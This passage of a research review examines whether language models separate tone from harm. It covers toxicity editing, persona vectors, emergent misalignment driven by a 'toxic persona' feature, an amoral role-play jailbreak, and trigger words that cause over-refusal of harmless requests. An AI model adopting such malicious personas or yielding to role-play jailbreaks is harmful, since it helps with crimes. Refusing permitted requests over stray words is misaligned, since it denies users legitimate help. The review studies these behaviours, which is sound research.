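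Paired sentences give better control over what a direction represents. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, used ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs each toxic sentence with a neutral rewrite of the same meaning. An invented pair would be "This update is total crap" and "This update is very bad". If an activation were simply the sum of a part for meaning, $m$, and a part for manner, $t$, then subtracting one sentence from the other would leave manner alone:

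$$h(x_{\text{toxic}}) - h(x_{\text{neutral}}) = (m + t_{\text{toxic}}) - (m + t_{\text{neutral}}) = t_{\text{toxic}} - t_{\text{neutral}}.$$

A direction computed from pairs of toxic sentences and their civil rewrites won't capture tone alone, because activations are too complex and some sentences can't be made civil without losing part of their meaning. A politely worded threat, for example, is still a threat. Even so, this direction should be much closer to pure tone than one computed from unrelated toxic and ordinary texts.

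Beniwal and Singh scored the output of five small models with two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, which flag categories such as violence, hate and privacy violations. The classifiers' flag rates on identical text differed by 25 to 40 percentage points. For the unedited Llama-3.2-3B, Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of the output and PolyGuard 37.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to PolyGuard also penalising refusals and evasive answers, while Llama Guard targets explicitly harmful content.

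They then edited the models' weights to cancel the difference between toxic and neutral sentences. In Llama-3.2-3B, editing MLP weights in five layers reduced the share of output that Llama Guard flagged as harmful from 2.2% to 1.0%, and the share that PolyGuard flagged from 37.8% to 32.2%, with a small loss of fluency. So an edit based on the manner of sentences slightly reduced output classified as harmful. Some of this reduction may reflect a change in manner rather than content, because hateful content and abusive wording often occur together.

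Editing the attention weights instead increased PolyGuard's rate by 3.6 points in the same model, while Llama Guard tended to show an improvement after these edits. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the models may have started to refuse more often. If so, an edit based on tone changed refusal, which bears on whether models represent the two separately. But they inferred the refusals from the disagreement between the two classifiers, so the evidence is weak until someone counts refusals directly.

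A falling toxicity score can also be meaningless, because a model that writes gibberish will score low too. At the strongest setting, across ten layers, both classifiers flagged none of Llama-3.2-3B's output, but the model's perplexity had risen from 22 to 9,297.

### Where toxicity appears in the network

Mohammad and Bayazıt found that harm directions grow through the middle layers. Toxicity consistently appearing in other layers would be some evidence that the model handles tone and harm separately, but Beniwal and Singh found no consistent location for it. With one method, they found the strongest signal in the early layers of TinyLlama and in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B. With another, they found it mainly in the first few MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The second method sums the absolute differences between toxic and neutral activations without adjusting for each layer's overall activation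 size, so it may partly pick out layers where all activations are large.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, looked only at the final layer. They collected toxic continuations and removed each word or word piece in turn, labelling it toxic if its removal lowered a classifier's score by enough. Next, they calculated which changes to the final activation would make each toxic token more likely, and found the few dimensions $P$ that these changes had in common. While the model wrote, they removed part of the activation along those dimensions:

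$$h' = h - \beta P h,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. This reduced average toxicity by 38% in Mistral-7B and 34% in a version fine-tuned on demonstrations.

The method probably suppresses offensive vocabulary more than it suppresses any judgment that a text is offensive, since it adjusts the probabilities of individual words just before the model picks one. Arditi and colleagues excluded late layers from their search for a refusal direction because of a similar worry.

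In 2024, Lee and colleagues studied how toxicity is reduced by preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They identified individual "toxic vectors" inside the model that correlated with harmful output. According to Singh and colleagues, Yang and colleagues later showed that these vectors do not fully account for toxicity, because other components of the model can reconstruct the toxic directions. Singh and colleagues take these results, together with successful attacks on trained models, to suggest that preference training mostly changes which outputs are likely and leaves the features behind toxicity in place. A chat model that always writes courteously may therefore still represent rudeness, and its refusals could still depend on that representation.

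### A rude character and an evil one

The work closest to a direct comparison of tone and malice uses persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, to extract vectors for four traits, including "evil" and "impolite", throughout the training of OLMo-3-7B.

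Their "impolite" covers rude, dismissive or condescending behaviour, and their "evil" means actively seeking to harm or manipulate people out of malice. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines evil similarly but adds taking satisfaction in human pain. Harmfulness differs from evil under both definitions because it doesn't require malice. Someone who defrauds pensioners only for the money may bear them no malice but harms them just as much.

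Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him. One sentence began with Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, full of cash. For each trait they used five pairs of opposite descriptions and 20 situations. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or failed to express the trait. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining text for each of the two opposites and subtracted one average from the other.

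The descriptions do not separate malice from manner very well. The evil Alex chooses words that wound, and his opposite is a thoughtful helper. The impolite Alex has no patience for pleasantries, and his opposite is warm and attentive. Both subtractions therefore contrast a cold manner with a warm one. Suppose an activation has one number for malice and another for coldness, and both of the kind characters are at $(0, 0)$. If the evil Alex is at $(4, 3)$ and the impolite one at $(0, 5)$, the cosine between the two persona vectors is

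$$\frac{4 \times 0 + 3 \times 5}{5 \times 5} = 0.6,$$

although the model in this example represents malice and coldness with entirely separate numbers. A courteous villain at $(4, 0)$ would have given a cosine of zero.

The researchers plotted the vectors from successive stages of pretraining in two dimensions. The evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel, and the researchers suggest that the two representations "may be intertwined". The coldness in both contrasts or general changes in the model that affect many vectors at once could also explain the parallel movement. A two-dimensional plot also discards most of the information in vectors with thousands of entries. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the traits separated more cleanly.

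A low cosine between the "evil" and "impolite" vectors wouldn't be much evidence that the traits are separate either, because vectors for the same trait can differ just as much. The researchers made three versions of the evil vector, from descriptions, dialogues and stories, and all the cosines between them were below 0.5. Yet each version also made the model more evil on the other kinds of text. On dialogues, the story vector raised the evil score by 25.5 points out of 100, more than the 18.8 points from the dialogue vector.

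The training stages after pretraining provide better evidence. OLMo-3 went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the persona vectors to the model after each stage and measured how much its behaviour changed. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector's effect and strengthened the evil vector's. The evil vector became less effective only with preference training. The researchers attribute this difference to the training data, since the example answers were polite and the preference data discouraged harmful content.

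Apertus showed the opposite imbalance. Evil vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the final chat model, while impolite vectors mostly still worked. Training can thus reduce a model's susceptibility to rudeness without reducing its susceptibility to malice, and apparently also the reverse. This is fairly good evidence that the two are separable, though the researchers used a separately chosen steering strength for each trait, and they suspect that the increase for evil in OLMo-3 partly reflects how much easier it is to draw traits out of a model that follows instructions. They also describe the pattern as consistent with harm and refusal lying along different axes, but neither vector is a refusal vector, so the result bears more on the distinction between malice and manner.

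The evil and impolite vectors form long before safety training. In OLMo-3, working persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors extracted that early could still steer the finished chat model.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Another way to study the link is to train a model on harmful but civil text and see whether its manner changes too. Research on emergent misalignment comes close to this. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, leads it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

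Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested harmfulness probes.) After training on bad car advice, the model answered a user who needed cash quickly with a numbered list that suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, but contained nothing rude.

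Some of the training advice was absurdly wrong, while some contained more technical detail and was harder to recognise as bad. The subtle advice caused slightly more misalignment, so training data don't have to sound outrageous to cause it. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the graders treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on the obviously bad advice gave more of them.

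The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to see what training had changed inside the model. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test prompts before and after training, and took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered with each of these and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The most effective was a feature they call the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

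This feature controls more than rudeness, despite its name. The researchers defined misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and rudeness alone doesn't meet that definition. It is still unclear whether the feature is active when a model gives harmful advice politely. One could test this by measuring the feature's activity on the same harmful advice written politely and abusively, and on abusive but harmless replies. High activity on the polite harmful advice and low activity on the harmless replies would indicate that the feature represents malice.

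Some evidence suggests that it represents a character who combines malice with a certain manner. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini writes before answering sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona. These labels describe an attitude as much as an intention to hurt anyone. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use in jailbreaks, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models.

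Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text linked to the features that drove misalignment, and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. The mixture may arise because villains in stories often sound menacing as well as doing harm. A model trained to predict such stories could learn to represent the two together, or at least to activate one when the other is active. The correlation would then come from the training text, much as the correlation between harm and wording in the probe studies came from the choice of prompts.

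This mixture doesn't depend on training a model to refuse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, the ordinary one and one that had never had safety training, and both became about equally misaligned.

### The assistant's default tone

Training on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 GPT-4o features whose activity had fallen most and tested whether restoring them made the misaligned models behave well again.

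The most effective feature is active on explanatory, instructional text and at the marker that opens each assistant message. The blog post likens that text to ChatGPT's default tone. Restoring this feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, without making the answers incoherent. Several other features that helped also seem to involve a serious or considerate manner. One concerns directive advice and is associated with words such as "respectfully" and "thoughtfully". Another is active on legal and financial documents, and a third on announcements of sad news.

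Pushing a model towards sober, explanatory prose made it less malicious, which is the strongest evidence so far that tone and malice are linked in what a model writes. But subtracting these features from the original model did little to make it misaligned in many cases. When the researchers subtracted the strongest one, GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", so GPT-4o can lose its usual tone without becoming malicious. The researchers conclude that features of this kind protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona drives it.

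The result doesn't show that the assistant's tone leads to refusal. The test questions included harmless ones, such as what to do when bored, and a misaligned model fails them by volunteering something malicious. A request for help with a crime is different, because a model can give the instructions in sober, explanatory prose. Both OpenAI studies are about GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so newer models may have different features.

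### The assistant axis and harmful requests

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, did test harmful requests. They used the assistant axis, a direction that other researchers had introduced for English:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{role-play}}.$$

The first term is the model's average activation when it answers questions as itself, and the second is its average activation when it answers the same questions while playing a role. Yoo and colleagues computed the axis in 31 languages for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and tested steering in nine of those languages.

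The experiment used 315 unsafe requests in each of the nine languages, all preceded by a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral character. Another model judged whether each reply gave clear and useful help with the harmful request.

| Steering | Share of replies giving harmful help |
|---|---|
| Towards the assistant | 22.9% |
| None | 51.1% |
| Towards role-play | 57.7% |

The axis seems to reflect the difference between practical advice and fiction at least as much as the difference between polite and rude, so it isn't a measure of courtesy or a good basis for concluding that an assistant-like manner makes a model safer. The 30 roles at the end opposite the assistant included an angel, a caregiver and a teacher, who presumably speak kindly, as well as a hacker and a provocateur. When the researchers looked for the words most closely tied to the axis, "recommendations" or "policies"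 came first in 26 of the 31 languages, while the words at the opposite end were mostly Chinese literary terms.

A more direct explanation for the drop in harmful help is that the jailbreak works by making the model play a character, and steering towards the assistant pushes the model out of that character. Yoo and colleagues chose this jailbreak because they expected the axis to be effective against it. A similar drop for plain harmful requests, without role-play, would be better evidence that the assistant's manner itself matters. The judge also scored refusals the same as other harmless replies and did not rate tone, so the results don't show how many of the safer replies were refusals or whether their tone had changed.

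Differences between the languages' assistant axes provide little evidence about tone. Cosines to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and they rose with the amount of web text available in a language (a rank correlation of 0.774). This suggests that the differences reflect the quantity of training data more than cultural norms of politeness. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 points more harmful help than steering along the English axis.

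### Which kinds of separation have been tested for tone

Applying the four senses of "represented separately" to tone gives an uneven picture.

| Sense | Evidence on tone | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | ParaDetox sentences with the same meaning but different manner produce different activations | A probe for the politeness of requests, tested on new topics with harm held fixed |
| Distinct | "Evil" and "impolite" have separate vectors, though both contrast cold with warm | The angle between a request's tone and its harmfulness, measured at the same token |
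| Dissociable | Training weakened the impolite vector's effect without weakening the evil vector's | The same result for rude and harmful requests |
| Used | Only a suggestion that edits based on toxic wording may have increased refusals | A count of refusals after steering the representation of a request's tone |

The first three rows give some evidence that models can represent manner separately from malice. The evidence is weaker for harmful requests, because most of it concerns how a model writes. Studying the fourth sense would show whether refusal depends on tone, but these studies barely examine it.

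The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could write polite and rude versions of the same requests, subtract the average activation at the end of the polite instructions from that of the rude ones, and add the resulting direction to new requests, both harmful and harmless. Counting refusals would show whether the direction affects refusal, and Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score would help explain why. If adding rudeness increased refusals but left the score unchanged, tone would probably be affecting refusal directly. If the score also rose, the model might be refusing rude requests because it represents them as more harmful.

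## Experiments that vary harm and wording independently

Harm and wording usually vary together, so the best way to find out which of them refusal depends on is to change one and hold the other fixed. Wang and colleagues did this with their harmless rewrites, but to test probes, not refusal. Other researchers have changed the wording of requests and counted refusals.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, a researcher tests every combination of the properties being studied. Suppose a model receives harmful and harmless requests, each in a rude and a polite version, and refuses them at these hypothetical rates.

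| | Rude | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 85% |
| Harmless | 20% | 5% |

The effect of harm is the average refusal rate for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

$$\frac{95 + 85}{2} - \frac{20 + 5}{2} = 77.5 \text{ points}.$$

So a harmful request is 77.5 points more likely to be refused than a harmless one, averaged over the two tones. The effect of tone is the same calculation on the columns:

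$$\frac{95 + 20}{2} - \frac{85 + 5}{2} = 12.5 \text{ points}.$$

Rudeness therefore adds 12.5 points, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. This model depends mostly on harm, but not only on harm.

In the table, rudeness raises the refusal rate by 15 points on harmless requests and 10 points on harmful ones. Statisticians call this 5-point difference an interaction. Here, rudeness increases over-refusal more than it increases refusal of harmful requests. An interaction can also come from a ceiling, since a model that already refuses 85% of polite harmful requests can increase its refusal rate by at most 15 points.

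If every harmful prompt in a dataset were rude and every harmless one polite, the dataset would provide only the 95% and 5% figures, and there would be no way to tell how much of the 90-point difference came from harm and how much from tone.

The calculation assumes that the two versions of a request ask for the same thing. If the rude version also asks for something slightly more harmful, part of the "tone" effect comes from the difference in harm. Many of the experiments on wording are open to this objection.

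### Adding a word that doesn't belong

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much single words affect refusal in eight open chat models with up to 27 billion parameters. They sampled at least ten replies to each prompt and counted a reply as a refusal if the model said it could not or would not do what the user asked, even if it then answered.

One experiment added a single unrelated harm word, such as "bomb", to the end of an otherwise unchanged prompt. Refusal rose in every model, by 10 to 49 points. The increase was smallest in the smallest Qwen3.5 model and largest in the biggest, so greater size did not remove the sensitivity.

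The source dataset labels these 130 prompts "harmful", but the models refused them only 3% to 22% of the time before the change. The researchers had picked prompts that every model answered at least some of the time, so the increase of 10 to 49 points in refusal rate applies only to requests of that kind. Prompts that a model always refuses would have shown no increase.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time and added one of ten words that they expected to have a strong effect on refusal. The model refused 37 percentage points more often with these words than with neutral ones. The ten words were extreme cases chosen from tens of thousands, so a typical alarming word would probably raise refusal less.

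Most of the ten were sexual terms or slurs, and such words generally ranked above the names of weapons. This matters for tone because these words make a text offensive as well as alarming. A swear word aimed at the model might make refusal more likely for the same reason. But a stray slur at the end of a prompt isn't really a rude request, and the researchers did not test insults or courtesy.

### A direction shared by harm words

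To see what harm words change inside a model, Zhang and colleagues crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word and a neutral word of matching length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every prompt and pair, they added each word in turn and recorded the activations at the last two template tokens before the reply. They then subtracted:

$$D_{pw} = h_{pw}^{\text{harm}} - h_{pw}^{\text{neutral}},$$

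where $p$ is the prompt and $w$ the word pair. Both versions contain the same prompt and one extra word, so the subtraction removes the prompt's own content and the effect of adding any word at all.

What remains can still depend on the prompt and on the particular word. The researchers separated these influences by averaging:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change over all prompts and word pairs, $A_p$ is what one prompt adds to it, $B_w$ is what one word pair adds, and $I_{pw}$ is whatever is specific to that combination of prompt and word pair.

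As an invented example with single numbers, suppose the first word pair changes an activation by 5 in one prompt and 3 in another, and the second pair changes it by 3 and 1. The overall average is 3, so $\mu = 3$. The changes in the first prompt, 5 and 3, average 4, which is 1 above the overall average, so $A_1 = 1$. The first pair's changes are also 5 and 3, so $B_1 = 1$. The sum $\mu + A_1 + B_1$ is $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$, which equals the first pair's change in the first prompt, so $I$ is 0 there.

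In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part $\mu$ made up 30% of the squared length of the changes at one of the two tokens, twice the share made up by differences between words. When the researchers computed the direction of $\mu$ from some prompts and words and tested it on others, 95% of the new changes pointed the same way along it. Prompts that moved further along this direction tended to show larger increases in refusal (rank correlation 0.65).

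In all eight models, adding the direction raised refusal and subtracting it lowered refusal, while random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of the harmless prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench, and subtracting three times the average change $\mu$ lowered this only to 67.1%. Either much of the over-refusal has other causes, or changing two tokens at one layer is not enough to remove it.

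Zhang and colleagues built this direction from words rather than from refused and answered requests, which avoids the usual mixture of harm and refusal in the data. It may still be largely a refusal direction, because they measured it just before the reply. At the harm word itself, the change was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. The direction shared across words appeared later, and in Qwen3.5-4B the MLPs in the later layers produced most of it. That would fit a model that first represents the word's meaning and then converts it into a tendency to refuse.

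### Synonyms and style words

Stray words are unusual in a prompt, so the researchers also replaced one of the original words in each harmless OR-Bench prompt that a model refused. An invented example is changing "kill a Python process" to "stop a Python process". Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

Part of this fall may come from changes in meaning. A language model that had not helped write the replacements judged only 61% of the edited prompts to be the same request as the original, and a second judge accepted 79%. For replacements of unimportant words, the two judges accepted at least 81% and 95%, respectively. When Zhang and colleagues kept only edits that both judges accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points. This smaller range is a better estimate of the effect of wording alone, though no human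 checked the meanings.

Adding words that name a playful or literary style made Qwen3.5-4B less likely to refuse harmless prompts. The researchers tested ten such words on 96 prompts that the model tended to refuse, and refusal fell by 30 points compared with neutral words of the same length. Words suggesting an educational or professional purpose did not lower refusal, though the researchers had expected them to.

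The added word sets the tone of the reply rather than the request, and the model carried out the request in the style the word named. Asking for a whimsical account of a subject is different from asking for a plain explanation, and the whimsical account may be less useful to a person with bad intentions. The result therefore gives little reason to expect that a polite request would have the same effect.

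The researchers also added 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused, and scored each word by how far it moved activations along the shared direction. The scores predicted how 40 selected words would affect refusal on new prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Each of the other seven models had its own scores, whose correlations with refusal ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

A word's score, however, depends on the request around it. When the researchers repeated the scoring on harmless prompts that the model normally answers, the new ranking correlated with the original at only 0.32. "Bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. Words such as "phytoplankton" scored high in the new ranking without changing refusal, so the direction also responds to some things unrelated to refusal.

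### A reflex or a changed interpretation

There are two possible explanations for why a stray word makes a model refuse. The word could trigger refusal directly, whatever the request says, or it could change how the model interprets the request, which then leads the model to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that an inserted word triggers refusal by reflex. In a separate chat, they asked Qwen3.5-4B to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. Even on prompts where it named the word with more than 90% probability, the word raised refusal by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position. The model was no less likely to refuse when it was better at spotting the word.

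Results on the harmless prompts suggest that an alarming word changes how the model interprets the request. When Qwen3.5-4B refused these prompts after such a word was added, 98.6% of its refusals treated the word as part of what the user wanted. Two other results also suggest a change in interpretation. The model followed the style words as instructions, and the shared direction separated XSTest's harmless prompts from their harmful counterparts with an AUROC of at least 0.94. Both sets of prompts contain "kill", so a response to the word alone could not separate them.

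These findings are compatible because they come from different prompts and chats. A model that can find an odd word when asked to may not look for one when it is answering a request. The fact that Qwen can identify the stray word therefore doesn't show that it disregarded the word when it refused.

The 98.6% figure isn't conclusive either, because a model that refuses automatically still has to write an explanation, and the alarming word is the obvious thing to mention. Joad and colleagues' steering results show that the reason a model gives for refusing can depend on how a researcher caused the refusal.

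A changed interpretation seems somewhat more likely for the harmless prompts, mainly because of the XSTest comparison. If the model interprets the stray word as part of the request, the request as interpreted may be more harmful than the original, and the refusal would be a response to that misread harm. One test would be to tell the model, in the same chat, that the last word is a typing error. A return to the original level of refusal would favor the changed interpretation, while a level that stayed high would favor the reflex.

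### How the effects of harm and wording compare

Zhang and colleagues show that wording matters, but they did not compare matched harmful and harmless requests, so their figures don't show how the effect of wording compares with that of harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a pre-registered comparison on a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, in which harm affected refusal far more than trigger words did. The model refused 66% of harmful prompts with trigger words, 59% of harmful prompts without them, and 12% of harmless prompts with them.

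The 7-point difference between the two harmful groups is a fairly clean measure of the effect of trigger words, since both groups came from AdvBench. The larger difference, between harmful and harmless prompts, is a less clean measure of the effect of harm, because the harmless prompts came from XSTest and so also differed in form and source.

This result can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues' if wording decides many borderline cases but matters little for clearly harmful ones. Their largest effects come from prompts that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, where a small change can alter the outcome. A plainly harmful AdvBench instruction stays harmful without its most alarming words, and the rest of the prompt still contains plenty of evidence of the harm.

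*Mood Matters* crosses harm with wording more completely, varying grammatical form instead of trigger words. The researchers took 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones on related subjects, then rewrote each in seven other forms. The table compares commands with the form in which Gemma-2-2B refused harmful requests least often.

| | Command | Least-refused form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 76% |
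| Harmless | 25% | 8% |

Calculated as in the invented example, the effect of harm is 71.5 points and the effect of grammar is 20.5 points. The grammar figure is close to grammar's largest effect in this model, since the table uses the grammatical form with the largest effect on harmful prompts. The effect of grammar is 7 points larger on harmful requests than on harmless ones (24 against 17), but that difference could easily be due to chance, because with 100 prompts in each cell its standard error is about 6.7 points if the cells are treated as independent.

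The researchers also found a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with commands and strengthened it while Gemma read harmless prompts that weren't phrased as commands. Gemma then refused between 49% and 66% of the prompts it had previously answered. The harmless prompts in the main test were chosen to sound harmful, which may be why grammar affected them at all. The researchers found no evidence that writing everyday requests as commands makes the model refuse them. When they weakened the feature in harmful commands, Gemma still refused most of those commands. They conclude that refusal depends on a combination of harmful meaning and grammatical form, but that harmful meaning can sustain a refusal without the command form.

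They also measured the models' internal representation of harm, using a version of Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score. The score classified about 70% of prompts correctly in every grammatical form, and the researchers infer that changing the form leaves the models' recognition of harm intact. This evidence is only moderately convincing, because guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a score can shift considerably without crossing the classification threshold.

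This experiment is probably the closest to a test of politeness. In politeness theory, an unsoftened command is a more direct imposition than a question, so changing the grammar often changes the courtesy as well. But a command can be courteous ("Please take a seat") and a question can be rude ("Are you stupid?"). The study didn't measure courtesy, so its figures can't be read as effects of tone.

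### Polite and rude requests

Most research on politeness towards language models measures whether the answers are correct. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared polite, neutral and very rude versions of test questions in three models and found that most differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. It suggests safety compliance as a topic for future work. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) also tested tone on multiple-choice questions. Neither study shows whether rude users get more refusals.

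In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (2025), Vinay, Spitale and colleagues tested harmful requests. They described a character who likes to spread disinformation and asked older OpenAI models to write social media posts for him on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They varied the tone of the request and the system message, a short instruction that sets the model's role. The table shows how often the models produced disinformation.

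| Model and system message | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "an AI assistant" | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "a helpful assistant" | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "an AI assistant" | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "a helpful assistant" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, an impolite request to GPT-3.5 Turbo produced disinformation 66 percentage points less often than a polite one. In the second row, the gap is only 2 points, although the system message differs by little more than the word "helpful". GPT-4 showed hardly any effect of tone. Both models are long out of date, and the result is mainly useful as a warning against generalising from one set-up.

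The wording of the requests weakens the result further. Each tone had only one template, so the effect of any other quirk in its wording would look like an effect of tone. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the templates, asking for a polite version that was likely to succeed and an impolite one that was unlikely to, which selects for the difference they were trying to measure. The impolite template also dropped the words "an example of", so it asked for a post directly, while the other two asked for a sample of what the character might write. A model could treat the request for a sample as more innocent. The count of failures also included accurate posts as well as refusals.

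Later studies tested more models and had broadly similar results. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested 16 models and found that hostile versions of harmful requests drew harmful answers less often than polite versions did, at 4.4% against 7.8% on HarmBench.

Formality may matter too. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on harmful requests written in five ways. The models gave unsafe or partly unsafe answers to 63.3% of requests in formal Bengali, compared with 45.8% in colloquial Bengali mixed with English. The formal versions read like newspaper reports and the colloquial ones like appeals to a friend or pleas in an emergency, so the apparent purpose of the requests changed along with their formality. The researchers attribute the gap to writing style alone, but they also suggest that models treat the formal versions as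 investigative journalism, which is an effect of purpose more than of tone.

These studies give weak evidence that courteous or formal wording makes models somewhat more willing to help with harm. None of them tested the same tones on harmless requests, so their results would fill only the top row of the invented table. A model that gives hostile users less help with harmful requests may also refuse their harmless ones, or it may treat hostility as a sign of bad intent only when the request is already suspicious. These two possibilities would lead to different results in the bottom row and would require different changes to training.

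### An experiment that would cross all three

No published study seems to vary harm and politeness independently and measure both refusals and activations. A researcher could build one from existing matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as Reblitz-Richardson's, by writing polite, plain and rude versions of each request.

The results on single words suggest splitting the rude version into one with profanity and one without. "Listen, you useless machine" is rude but not profane, while "damn" or a sexual term may affect refusal through vocabulary alone. If only the profane version raised refusal, the model would be responding to particular words and not to disrespect. Every request should have the same grammatical form, such as a command, since commands and questions already differ.

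The position of the polite or rude words also matters, because Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the end of the instruction. An insult placed there would change the token that the researcher wants to measure. The researcher could avoid this by putting the polite or rude words at the start and using the same final words and punctuation in every version. People who don't know the purpose of the study should also check that each version is a request for the same thing, because many of Zhang and colleagues' synonyms failed that test.

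The set would have to be large. A researcher would need about 1,200 requests in each cell, if the cells were independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point interaction in the invented table at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the same request in every tone would probably reduce that number. The set should include borderline requests, because if a model refuses every harmful request, the results can't show an effect of tone. The researcher should report clear cases separately so that the borderline ones don't exaggerate the importance of wording.

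For each version, the researcher would record whether the model refused, along with the harmfulness and refusal scores, to help show how tone affects refusal. Suppose that rudeness raises the refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points and the harmfulness score by 0.01, and that among polite requests, a score 0.01 higher goes with a refusal rate 4 points higher. Then about 4 of the 12.5 points could come from the model representing rude requests as more harmful, and the other 8.5 would have to come from something else. This estimate rests on a correlation and could be wrong if, for example, requests with higher scores also contain more alarming words. The researcher could check it by steering the model's representation of tone directly.

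## What safety training teaches models to refuse

In experiments that vary harm and wording independently, refusal depends on both. Safety training could produce this pattern even in a model that represents harm well. Probes separate harmful from harmless prompts about as well in base models as in chat models, so a model probably has a usable harm signal before it learns to refuse, but safety training doesn't require it to use that signal.

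Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the replies in a set of examples more probable. These replies are refusals for harmful requests and answers for harmless ones. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals often need to make up only about 5% of the examples for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The model can reduce its training error by relying on any feature of a request that helps predict whether the reply is a refusal or an answer, even one unrelated to harm.

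Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The phrase "can you help me" happens to appear mostly in the harmful ones, and the model's harm signal is good but imperfect.

| | Harmful requests, refused | Harmless requests, answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harm signal is high | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Contains "can you help me" | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A model that refuses whenever the signal is high handles 180 of the 200 requests correctly, and one that refuses whenever the phrase appears handles 170 correctly. If the phrase and the signal are unrelated within each group, using both gets no more requests right than using the signal alone. But using both does reduce the training error, which depends on how probable the model makes each reply. Among low-signal requests, 8 harmful and 9 harmless ones contain the phrase, while 2 harmful and 81 harmless ones lack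 it. A model that fits these data would refuse a low-signal request with probability 8/17, or 47%, if it contains the phrase, and 2/83, or 2%, if it doesn't.

The phrase makes such a large difference even though the model has a good harm signal and uses it. The problem could still occur with a perfect signal, because a rule that also gave the phrase a little weight would still fit every example.

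### Refusing what is left when the harm is gone

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for cues of this kind in real training data. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training prompt. For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They kept a cleaned prompt only if GPT-4o would answer it. They call the remaining text a refusal trigger.

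They then trained models on the original harmful prompts and tested them on the cleaned ones. A number $\alpha$ sets the balance between two parts of the training error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusing harmful prompts}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answering harmless prompts}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the model trains only on refusals, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ ordinary harmless examples get most of the weight. The table shows how often a version of Llama-3-8B refused the cleaned prompts and three increasingly loose rewordings of them.

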